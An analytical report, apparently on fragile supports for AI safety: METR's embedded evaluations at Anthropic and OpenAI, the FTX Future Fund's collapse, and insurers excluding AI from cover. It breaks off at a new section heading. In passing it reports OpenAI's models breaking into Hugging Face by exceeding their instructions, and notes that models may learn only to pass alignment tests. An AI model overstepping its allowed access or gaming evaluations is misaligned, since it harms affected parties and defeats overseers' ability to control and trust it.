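An earlier review is the clearest sign that METR changes what developers do. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its own staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, and it expected Anthropic to change the public version of the report in response to the review.

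A second possible effect came in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The reason it gave was its expectations of future models, not its observations of current ones, so it is unclear whether METR's review influenced the decision.

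OpenAI might also have extended its monitoring without METR, because it was under heavy pressure after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. Developers also choose when to let an evaluator in. A company that invites one is probably more willing than most to fix the problems the evaluator finds, so good results at Anthropic and OpenAI are a poor guide to what METR would achieve at a company that wanted to keep it out.

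Even a clear effect from METR's work would not show whether METR could be replaced. If METR finds a fault and the developer fixes it, METR has been useful, but another evaluator with the same access might have found the same fault. Only the loss of METR would show whether anyone else would do its work.

The harm from losing a role can also be smaller or larger than the benefit of gaining it. A developer might keep its extended monitoring after METR left, so some of the benefit would remain. But a developer might also have let its own review team shrink because METR was there, and a government might have put off hiring testers, so losing METR would do more harm than its arrival did good.

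### Who may redact, delay or end the access

An embedded evaluator is a third-party evaluator with continuing, employee-like access inside a developer. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving METR such access. According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), six METR staff have company hardware and desks and can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded assessors": METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

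| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Redaction | Anthropic may require narrow redactions | OpenAI may redact confidential information |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Independent, but OpenAI may request a delay |
| Ending the access | Apparently Anthropic's choice | Apparently OpenAI's choice |

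Anthropic's other evaluators, such as SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and fewer rights to publish. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that pledge while replacing METR with a more lenient evaluator.

METR's November assessment shows how much the right to redact can matter. The work began in August, two months before Anthropic announced the new arrangement, and Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely publish its main conclusions, and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a finding depended on them. It also printed a table of the important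 evidence it could and could not discuss.

A reader who doesn't want to take METR's word has the following to work with.

| Evidence | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's combined benchmark index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other reasonable methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
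| Redacted evidence, including an analysis of possible bottlenecks | Unknown |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times |

The public rows are consistent with both a doubling and an acceleration too small to worry many people. According to Bot Mutiny, METR said the lower figure of 1.4 might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The redacted evidence might settle the matter, but METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. So even the people who saw all the evidence were quite uncertain, and nobody else can check how they weighed it.

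Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November asking about the redactions. A week later, White (2026), the head of Anthropic's business in Britain and Ireland, refused to give the committee the full report or the missing information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena the report.

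Anthropic's reason is serious, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could help every competitor do it. But that reason doesn't explain why a legislature couldn't read the report in confidence, as METR's staff did.

### Is METR independent enough?

In September, Dario Amodei promised to let evaluators work inside Anthropic, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. The blogger Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is not, because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke.

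METR lacks the legal authority of a bank supervisor. It can only publish findings, and only about what Anthropic shows it. It can't stop a launch, though publishing does put some pressure on a company, particularly one that is about to sell shares.

The evidence since September mostly supports Gyges on staffing. The acceleration assessment examined one question at one company, and it took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. Six embedded staff and $71 million should allow more, but the staff still have to keep up with a company that METR believes is moving twice as fast as before.

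The argument about closeness draws on METR's own disclosures that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as conflicted. METR's record partly answers this concern. It has twice told Anthropic that the company's evidence was inadequate, and in November it published a less comfortable figure than the company had. An evaluator that only wanted to please the company would have done neither. But friendship could also affect which questions evaluators think to ask, and critical findings can't rule that out.

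The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, extends the criticism to the whole field, focusing on the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that includes METR and Transluce. In November the Forum published an open letter on how embedded evaluation should work, calling on developers to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Bak-Coleman traces a network in which wealthy people invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks readers to imagine the same arrangement with oil companies in place of AI developers.

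The Forum also has a written standard, AEF-1, of about 19 pages. It requires that the developer has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and that the evaluator discloses conflicts of interest, including any shares that a competitor of the developer holds in it. In a second article, Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, lists what it misses:

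- AEF-1 asks whether staff work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation, but not about recent jobs, past consulting or job offers. One person on METR's acceleration assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the checklist answer was still "No".
- A competitor of the developer may control the evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. It is unclear whether Anthropic still holds the stake or has any influence through it.
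- An evaluator that hopes for another invitation has a reason to be kind, and no checklist can remove it.

METR disclosed the job talks in its own report, which is Bak-Coleman's source for them, although the standard did not require it to. The easiest way to close this gap in the standard would be to lengthen the disclosure period. The journal *PNAS* counts any competing interest from the previous 48 months. Under that rule, Joe Benton, who left Anthropic for METR in August 2026, would have to declare his old job until August 2030 but could keep working.

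A ban on former employees would do more harm, because few people outside the frontier companies know how frontier models are trained. Anthropic wants evaluators to have both expertise and independence, but there is a tradeoff between the two. METR counts something as a conflict if a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust the assessment materially less. This works tolerably well when readers can see the evidence and check a conflicted evaluator's reasoning. When the developer has redacted the evidence, readers can only rely on their trust in the evaluator, so every conflict matters more.

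*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), an article from the think tank Brookings, warns that good access and perfect independence might still not produce useful results. People at METR share the concern. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), argued that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". An auditor needs a clear claim and an accepted way to check it. AI companies rarely make such claims about safety, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. A model that does well on an alignment test may have learned only to pass the test. If Cotra is right, METR currently supplies expert opinion, which is useful but harder for others to reproduce than a measurement.

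### Whether other evaluators could replace METR

METR's functions differ in how easily others could take them over.

| Function | Possible substitute | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizons of released models | Any well-funded group, using METR's public code and data | The cost of timing people on long tasks |
| Tests before release | Apollo Research and government institutes | The developer's permission |
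| Reviews of private risk reports | Possibly Apollo Research or Transluce | Permission, and experience with such reports |
| Comparisons of several companies' internal models | No obvious candidate | Permission from several competitors at once |

The other evaluators mostly have different specialities from METR. Apollo Research is best known for testing whether models deceive the people in charge of them, Transluce builds tools for studying models' behaviour, Goodfire examines models' internal workings, and SecureBio works on biological risks. Their work complements METR's, but each would have to develop new expertise to replace it.

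How long it took to replace METR would depend largely on the developers. METR had been independent for almost three years before Anthropic gave it employee-like access, which suggests that trust built up slowly. But OpenAI admitted four assessors at once, so a willing company can move quickly. If METR closed, its embedded staff could join another evaluator, much as freelance labellers moved from Scale to its competitors, and Anthropic could restore their access within weeks. But a company that no longer wanted scrutiny could choose not to replace them.

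Having several evaluators helps much less when one cause affects them all. If OpenAI decided to end outside assessment, it could dismiss all four assessors at once. The evaluators also share people (a METR board member was a founding adviser to Transluce), and many depend on the same donors.

A leak could also damage all the evaluators. METR holds confidential information from several competing developers, as Mercor did when hackers broke into its systems. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key in March 2026 and used it to run up a large bill on public models. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had left exposed by mistake, but they failed. METR believes that nobody reached sensitive information in either incident. It treated both as near misses and spent more on security. If the second attempt had exposed one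 developer's plans, the other developers would have had reason to shut METR out, and perhaps to restrict the other evaluators.

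## The collapse of the FTX Future Fund in 2022

AI safety groups have lost a shared donor before. The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 to pay for projects that might improve humanity's long-term prospects, and closed less than nine months later. Its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried and other executives of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. In November, a run on deposits exposed an $8 billion shortfall in FTX's customer accounts (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*). The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Bankman-Fried is serving a 25-year sentence for fraud.

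### The fund's share of the field's money

At its launch, the Future Fund planned to give at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly as much as $1 billion. By 1 September it had awarded $160 million, according to Fortune (2022). ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022) reports another $50 million or more promised by "regrantors". The fund had given over a hundred regrantors budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each, to hand out largely as they saw fit. Nobody has published a full account of how much the fund paid out. One informal guess at the time was that it had promised $190 million and failed to deliver $90 million of it.

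AI accounted for $20 million of the $132 million the fund had committed by June. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, estimates that the fund's AI safety grants had reached $32 million by August. The table compares this amount with the other main donors' grants a year later. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, mostly spends the money of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn provides most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money.

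| Donor | AI safety grants | Period | Median grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future Fund | $32 million | February to August 2022 | Just over $50,000 (all causes) |
| Open Philanthropy | $46 million | 2023 | $257,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $30 million | 2023 | $100,000 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $4.3 million | 2023 | $25,000 |

The last three gave about $80 million in 2023, or $40 million per half-year. If the Future Fund had kept giving at its 2022 rate alongside them, it would have supplied about 44% of the four donors' total. This figure is rough because big multi-year grants distort any single year and some of the Future Fund's $32 million may never have arrived. It also leaves out AI companies' spending on their own safety research, which *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts at about $32 million a year.

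By the formula from ecology, the Future Fund was closer to a dominant species than a keystone, since its importance was obvious from its size. But it was unusual in funding small projects quickly. Its staff usually approved a regrantor's proposal within 72 hours, and many of the grants were only enough to support one person for a few months. Open Philanthropy had far more money but was not set up to find and check hundreds of small projects.

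### Two years of repayments

The first effect was that promised money didn't arrive. Fortune reported that ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom with a grant from another of Bankman-Fried's foundations, learned that payments due in April 2023 and April 2024 were on hold. Unlike ProPublica, researchers living on a single grant often had no other donors to turn to.

Open Philanthropy invited applications from FTX grantees who worked on its priorities, which included AI risk. They were eligible if they had never received their money, or if they had received it but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy eventually paid $753,162 to help individuals change careers. That figure excludes its emergency grants to organisations, so it is a poor measure of the whole rescue.

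The second group had good reason to worry. American bankruptcy law can let an estate reclaim money that a failing company gave away in the two years before its bankruptcy, if the company got nothing of comparable value in return. Most charitable grants fit that description. The Alignment Research Center, where METR began, said it would return its entire $1.25 million grant. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs two websites where researchers discuss AI safety, had already spent nearly all of the roughly $4 million it received. It offered the estate a large part of what it had left, but the estate refused.

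In October 2023 the estate sought a subpoena for records of at least $6.5 million that FTX had sent to the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit (Bloomberg Law, *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information*, 2023). That December, Effective Ventures announced that it had repaid $26,786,503, everything it had received from FTX in 2022. Effective Ventures was the legal home of several charities in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. According to *EV updates*, it also decided to split those charities into separate organisations, partly because the collapse had shown the drawbacks of keeping them together.

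The estate's deadline for suing American grantees passed in November 2024, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*. A grantee in New Zealand commented there that the limit in his country might be six years. The Future Fund disappeared in days, but the risk of being sued left some of its grantees unsure for two years whether they could safely spend money they already had.

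Few closures resulted from FTX's collapse alone. Lightcone shut a shared office for AI safety researchers in Berkeley in March 2023. FTX had paid for much of it, but the managers had also come to doubt that the office was doing enough good. The best-known closure of the period was that of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which shut in April 2024 after a long dispute with the university.

### A higher bar for everybody

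The collapse also harmed groups that had never taken FTX's money. In November 2022 Open Philanthropy paused most new grants for what it called "longtermist" work, which covered AI risk, pandemics and building the community around them. It ended the pause after about six weeks but held new grants to a stricter standard.

Karnofsky (2023), in *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”*, explained how Open Philanthropy chose it. Holden Karnofsky, then one of its two chief executives, and his colleagues ranked nearly every longtermist grant of the previous 18 months, along with some that FTX's donors had made. They then worked out how much they could spend each year if the money had to last 20 to 50 years. The standard formula for this is

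s = r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

where s is yearly spending as a fraction of the starting capital, r is the return after inflation and n is the number of years. At a 5% return, s is about 8% for 20 years and 5.5% for 50. They went down the ranking until the budget ran out.

About 40% of the past 18 months' spending would have passed the new bar outright, and another 30% would have passed under certain conditions. Karnofsky's best single guess was 55%. An organisation with no connection to FTX could therefore lose its next Open Philanthropy grant because FTX's former grantees were now competing for the same money. This cascade is probably the clearest in AI safety so far.

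FTX's collapse was only one cause. Meta's share price fell by about 64% in 2022, which reduced Moskovitz's wealth, and the number of good applicants was growing anyway. Karnofsky still expected Open Philanthropy's total longtermist spending to stay level or rise, so measuring the loss by that total would have missed the harm to applicants who no longer qualified.

### FTX's shares in Anthropic

FTX's largest payment to an AI organisation was its investment in Anthropic. *How FTX’s collapse impacts AI* cites a New York Times count of more than $530 million given or promised to over 70 AI organisations, of which $500 million went to Anthropic. Bankman-Fried bought the stake, about 13.5% of the company, in late 2021, when Anthropic had about 40 employees and no product.

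Anthropic kept the money, and the estate could recover its losses by selling the shares FTX had received in return. New investors had diluted the stake to 7.84% by 2024, according to EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026). The estate sold most of it that year for $884 million. The largest buyer, a fund with ties to the government of Abu Dhabi, took nearly $500 million worth, according to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*. A second sale brought the total to about $1.34 billion, which went towards repaying FTX's customers.

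虎嗅网 calculates that the same shares would have been worth more than $30 billion at Anthropic's stock market launch in November 2026. EconoTimes' estimate of $117.6 billion is too high because it ignores dilution after 2024. Either sum is far larger than anything AI safety groups have ever received, but FTX had been illegally spending its customers' money, so counting the gain as a loss to charity is misleading.

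Anthropic also replaced its backer quickly. By February 2023 Google was reported to have invested about $300 million, and in September Amazon promised up to $4 billion. Nonprofits that study how AI might go wrong have far fewer possible backers, partly because they cannot sell shares.

### Recovery, and the effect of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 19 days after FTX's bankruptcy. Almost any comparison of AI safety before and after the collapse therefore also reflects the surge of public interest in AI that followed ChatGPT's release.

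Total funding for AI safety recovered after the collapse. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites an estimate that effective altruist donors spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019, and the three surviving donors in the table spent twice that in 2023. Funding from the main donors rose by an average of $13 million a year over the years the table covers, so the Future Fund's $32 million equaled about two and a half years of that growth. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy set aside about $40 million for technical safety research alone. METR's $71 million in commitments in 2026 was more than twice what the Future Fund gave to the whole field.

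The number of people and organisations in AI safety also kept growing, though the collapse may have slowed that growth. Stephen McAleese, who tracks the field, estimated that about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, and that the number of organisations was growing by more than 20% a year.

Much of the new money was probably a response to ChatGPT more than an effort to replace FTX. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. Later that year a group of AI companies promised $10 million for safety research, and OpenAI promised another $10 million. None of these programmes was set up to rescue the Future Fund's grantees.

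Small grants are a better test, because governments and companies rarely make them. In the second half of 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund, which specialises in small grants, was short by about $450,000 a month. Its sister fund for building the effective altruism community, which had less to gain from ChatGPT, was short by about $550,000 a month. Open Philanthropy's AI safety teams were limited more by a lack of staff to assess grants than by a lack of money. So a year after the collapse, the field had replaced more of the Future Fund's money than of its ability to find and fund small projects.

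### Who pays now

The field still depended on one donor. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated in late 2024 that more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety came from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation through Open Philanthropy. That year the foundation stopped supporting several kinds of work, including the online community that Lightcone serves. Lightcone had now lost two of its main backers in two years, the first to bankruptcy and the second to a change of mind.

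Government money has reduced this dependence for testing, though less for independent research. Britain's institute now has a budget of roughly $80 million a year, about as much as the three surviving donors gave in 2023. But the institute decides what to study, and a new government could cut its funding. In the United States, the National Science Foundation promised $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, but Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of it, so this public programme depended partly on the same donor.

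Anthropic's stock market launch could lead to donations far larger than any of these sums. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its estimate on the last private share price. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the pledge was worth $112 billion at the launch price of $83 a share. A thousandth of that would exceed the $76 million that Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to AI safety in 2023.

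None of this money is certain to arrive. Anthropic describes the pledges in its securities filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the amounts, dates or recipients. They can't sell most of their shares for up to a year after the launch. Employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which Anthropic will match with about $53 billion more, but many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some of the employees' money will pass through donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts with no deadline for paying out.

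Anthropic has separately put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion in late November, into the Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) gives AI job losses as an example of a problem the fund might address, and treats safety research as work the company mostly does itself. Outside safety groups may therefore get much less from this fund than its size suggests.

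### When donors' wealth depends on AI

Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the stock market launches of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. That would give AI safety groups many more possible donors, but not necessarily a steadier income. If n donors of equal size each have equally variable budgets, and the correlation between any two budgets is ρ, their combined giving is as steady as that of

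n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent donors. Ten donors with unrelated fortunes count as ten. If ρ is 0.8, they count as 10/8.2, or about 1.2.

Donors' fortunes have fallen together before. Bitcoin and Meta's shares each lost about 64% in 2022, so the field's two largest donors were both getting poorer before anyone knew about the fraud. Donors' investments overlap more now. According to 虎嗅网, Tallinn led Anthropic's first investment round in 2021 and Moskovitz joined it, so the field's two main surviving donors bought into the company whose founders may become the next major donors. Between 19 and 23 November 2026, a fall in Anthropic's share price cut the estimated value of the Public Benefit Fund, the employees' pledges and the company's match by about $12 billion, twelve times the most the Future Fund ever hoped to give in a year.

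However, budgets need not follow share prices closely. *Overall Open Philanthropy funding* found little correlation between Open Philanthropy's grants and estimates of Moskovitz's wealth. A foundation that spends 5 to 8% of its capital a year can keep making grants through a bad year, and a donor who sells shares early can avoid most of the risk. AI shares also have an advantage for funders of safety work, because if AI advances faster than expected, the shares will probably rise just as the work becomes more urgent.

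The advantage disappears if an accident causes the urgency. A disaster involving a frontier model could lower AI companies' share prices and, in the same week, create an urgent need for outside investigators. Donors might hold back even if they could still afford to give. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy paused because it needed time to work out what had changed, and a dozen donors facing the same shock might all wait for the same information.

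Donors with AI shares might also avoid paying for work that could lower the shares' value, such as a lawsuit against a developer, a campaign for a pause, or an evaluator if critics already doubt its independence from AI money. Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which lobbies for AI safeguards, and this is some evidence against that fear. But safeguards that apply to every developer may put Anthropic at little disadvantage to its rivals. A better test would be whether its founders funded work that threatened Anthropic in particular.

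## Insurers that withdraw cover for AI

Some insurers are preparing to reduce their cover for AI, much as Open Philanthropy paused new grants after FTX collapsed. The insurers can't estimate how much AI might cost them. Their withdrawal could matter for safety because insurers can make their customers more careful, and many companies can't do business without cover.

### How an insurer changes what its customers do

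An insurer can charge careful customers less. It can make cover conditional on a precaution, such as having a person approve large payments, and send auditors to check. It can also exclude a risk, so customers must pay for that kind of accident themselves.

American anaesthesia is one of the best examples of insurers improving safety. Anaesthetists' insurance premiums rose sharply in the 1970s, so their professional society and its members' insurers began pooling old claims to learn what kept going wrong. Insurers then cut premiums by 15 to 25% for anaesthetists who adopted the resulting practices. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Monitoring equipment also improved in those years, so the decline wasn't entirely due to insurers.

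Trout and colleagues make the fullest argument that insurers could do the same for AI. The lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance. His co-authors include people from other insurers and from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Pricing encourages care only if the insurer can tell which customers are careful. Suppose two companies use AI agents to pay invoices. One checks the agents' work and can expect to lose $50,000 a year, while the other doesn't and can expect to lose $150,000. An insurer that can't tell them apart charges each about $100,000. The careful company decides the policy is a bad deal, and the insurer is left with the careless one, whose expected claims exceed its premium. Economists call this adverse selection.

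CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that this lack of information is the main reason AI is hard to insure. It proposes that governments license private bodies to check companies' AI systems. The nonprofit Fathom, which developed that idea, sponsored the research.

### Cover that nobody priced

Most business policies don't mention AI, so they may cover it by accident. Lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). For example, the law firm Jones Day (2026) says that an employer whose AI hiring tool discriminates against applicants may be able to claim on its employment practices policy. Trout and colleagues report that as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent.

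That figure must be rough, because insurers know little about how their customers use AI. In a 2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's of London market, nearly half thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but the organisers warned that most answers were based on opinion rather than data. In a separate survey, one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

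Silent cover does almost nothing for safety, because an insurer that never asks about AI can't charge more for careless use or require safeguards. Such cover may even make customers less careful, since the insurer will pay for their mistakes.

Customers can recover little from the developers. OpenAI's standard terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, except for some intellectual property claims. A company that pays OpenAI $100,000 a year and loses $5 million because of a faulty answer could recover at most $100,000, and the company or its insurer would bear the rest.

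Even existing cover is uncertain. CSIS notes that some cyber policies may define a "user" as an employee or contractor. If so, they might not pay for damage caused by an agent that exceeded its instructions, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face.

### A thousand policies and one model provider

Accumulation risk is the risk that one event causes losses on many insurance policies at once. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies for $15,000 a year each. Each policy pays $1 million if the customer's AI system causes a serious loss, which has a 1% chance in any year. The insurer collects $15 million a year and, if the losses are unrelated, expects to pay about ten claims, or $10 million.

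Now suppose all 1,000 customers use the same provider's model, and the 1% is the chance of a faulty update that harms them all. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but in a year when such an update happens, the insurer owes $1 billion, or 67 years of premiums.

| | Unrelated losses | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Chance of a year with no claims | About 1 in 23,000 | 99 in 100 |
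| Claims in a 1-in-200 year | About $19 million | $1 billion |

The last row matters because European regulators require insurers to hold enough capital to survive a 1-in-200-year loss. Selling more policies usually makes an insurer's results steadier, but in this example another 1,000 policies would raise the worst loss to $2 billion.

Real portfolios fall between the two columns. Three providers account for more than 80% of business use of large models, according to Trout and colleagues, but most developers of AI applications keep a second provider's model ready. The backup helps if one provider's service fails, but not against an attack that works on every provider's models.

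Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude failures by the model provider but continue to cover customers' own mistakes. To apply that exclusion, an insurer has to prove where a fault began, which it can't do unless the customer has kept detailed records of what its AI agent did.

### Permission to exclude

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI from some policies. Berkley's proposed exclusion would apply to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks*. A company could therefore lose its cover because the person suing it had wrongly blamed AI.

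Most American insurers base their general liability policies on standard wordings from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which belongs to the data company Verisk. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three ISO exclusions for AI, any of which insurers have been able to add since January 2026.

| Form | What it excludes if the claim arises out of generative AI |
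|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from products and completed work |

The phrase "arising out of" is broad. Rosanes (2026) points out in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that a builder who used AI for a single estimate might have a later claim about the building excluded.

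By April 2026, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to withdraw cover for AI, with Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approving the most, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Connecticut has also passed a law that will let it license up to five private bodies to check AI systems, starting in July 2027.

Nobody seems to have counted how many policies now carry an AI exclusion. The best available figures are from Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, which found 4,078 records of AI exclusions in state filings up to 31 July 2026, compared with none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were in force. Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, seems to treat that number as a count of policies. But a filing only allows an insurer to use a wording, which it may then add to every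 policy or to none.

AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, said in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. In September, most insurers' policies still did not mention AI (Rosanes, 2026, *Most carriers are silent on AI*). So far, insurers have mostly gained the right to withdraw cover, and the next rounds of renewals will show how many use it. Verisk confirmed in July that it was working on wordings for AI agents, so more exclusions may follow.

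Insurers have understandable reasons to withdraw cover for AI. American consumers filed about 800 AI-related lawsuits against businesses in 2025, up 140% from the year before. The size of a loss is also hard to predict. Air Canada had to pay a customer 812 Canadian dollars because its chatbot invented a refund policy, while Anthropic settled a copyright case for $1.5 billion.

AI may nevertheless be getting safer per use. AIUC estimated that reported incidents doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew 4.5-fold a year, which would mean the rate of incidents fell by about 80% over that period. Trout and colleagues consider the data too noisy for a strong conclusion. Even if the rate fell, a few very large losses could still bankrupt an insurer.

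### What customers have done so far

There is no good evidence that the exclusions have slowed AI adoption. In one survey, about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed adoption, but they cited fear of errors, not lack of insurance. Among American building contractors, the share reporting a measurable effect of AI on their business rose from 17% in 2025 to 38% in 2026, the year the ISO exclusions became available. However, many of these contractors may not yet have renewed their policies under the new wordings.

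Some companies have probably lost cover for AI without realising it. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to insurers, says that most companies haven't bought AI policies and that many have lost cover (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). This is her opinion, and she has a product to sell, but it is plausible because few people read renewal notices closely. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

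Companies can buy some AI cover. Armilla sells up to $25 million per customer and AIUC up to $50 million. The insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven kinds of policy in June 2026. AXA XL covers only companies that develop or run their own generative models, not those that merely use a service such as ChatGPT.

The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, surveyed 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries in 2025. More than 90% wanted AI cover, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. Sales would be better evidence of demand, but none of these insurers appears to have published how many AI policies it has sold.

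### Terrorism cover after September 2001

The closest precedent for a sudden withdrawal of cover came after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Insurers had covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies without charging for it, much as they now cover AI, and the attacks cost them more than $30 billion. Reinsurers, which insure insurers, began excluding terrorism when their contracts came up for renewal, many of them on 1 January 2002. The Insurance Services Office (ISO) wrote standard exclusions, and 45 states had approved them by February 2002, according to the US Government Accountability Office.

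Property developers suffered most visibly because lenders often insisted on terrorism cover. In a survey by the Real Estate Roundtable, a lobby group, members reported that the lack of cover had delayed or cancelled more than $15 billion of property deals in 17 states. The group was campaigning for government help, so it had an incentive to report a high figure.

Trout and colleagues' claim that the collapse of terrorism insurance also "grounded commercial aviation" is misleading. The US government grounded flights on the day of the attacks for security reasons. Insurers later gave airlines seven days' notice that they would drastically cut one kind of cover, but governments provided a substitute before the notice ran out.

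Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in November 2002, fourteen months after the attacks. It cancelled the existing exclusions and made insurers offer terrorism cover. The government promised to pay 90% of each insurer's losses above a deductible, up to a total of $100 billion a year for all insurers and the government combined. In 2003 the deductible was 7% of the insurer's premiums. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $500 million in terrorism losses would therefore have paid the first $70 million and a tenth of the remaining $430 million, or $113 million in all, and the government would have paid the other $387 million.

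Even then, many companies did not want the cover. Only about a quarter of large American companies bought it in 2003, according to Marsh, though more than half did by 2005. Jeffrey Brown and colleagues found in 2004 that share prices in the industries the law was supposed to help, including construction and banking, did not rise on average as it moved through Congress. If the lack of cover had been seriously harming those industries, investors should have welcomed the law. But they may already have expected the government to pay for the next attack, in which case the law offered them little.

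The withdrawal therefore probably hurt some large building projects, because their lenders required the cover, but did little measurable damage to the wider economy. Few lenders seem to require AI cover so far, so an AI exclusion does less immediate harm. That would change if banks and large customers began asking for proof of AI cover.

### Childhood vaccines in the 1980s

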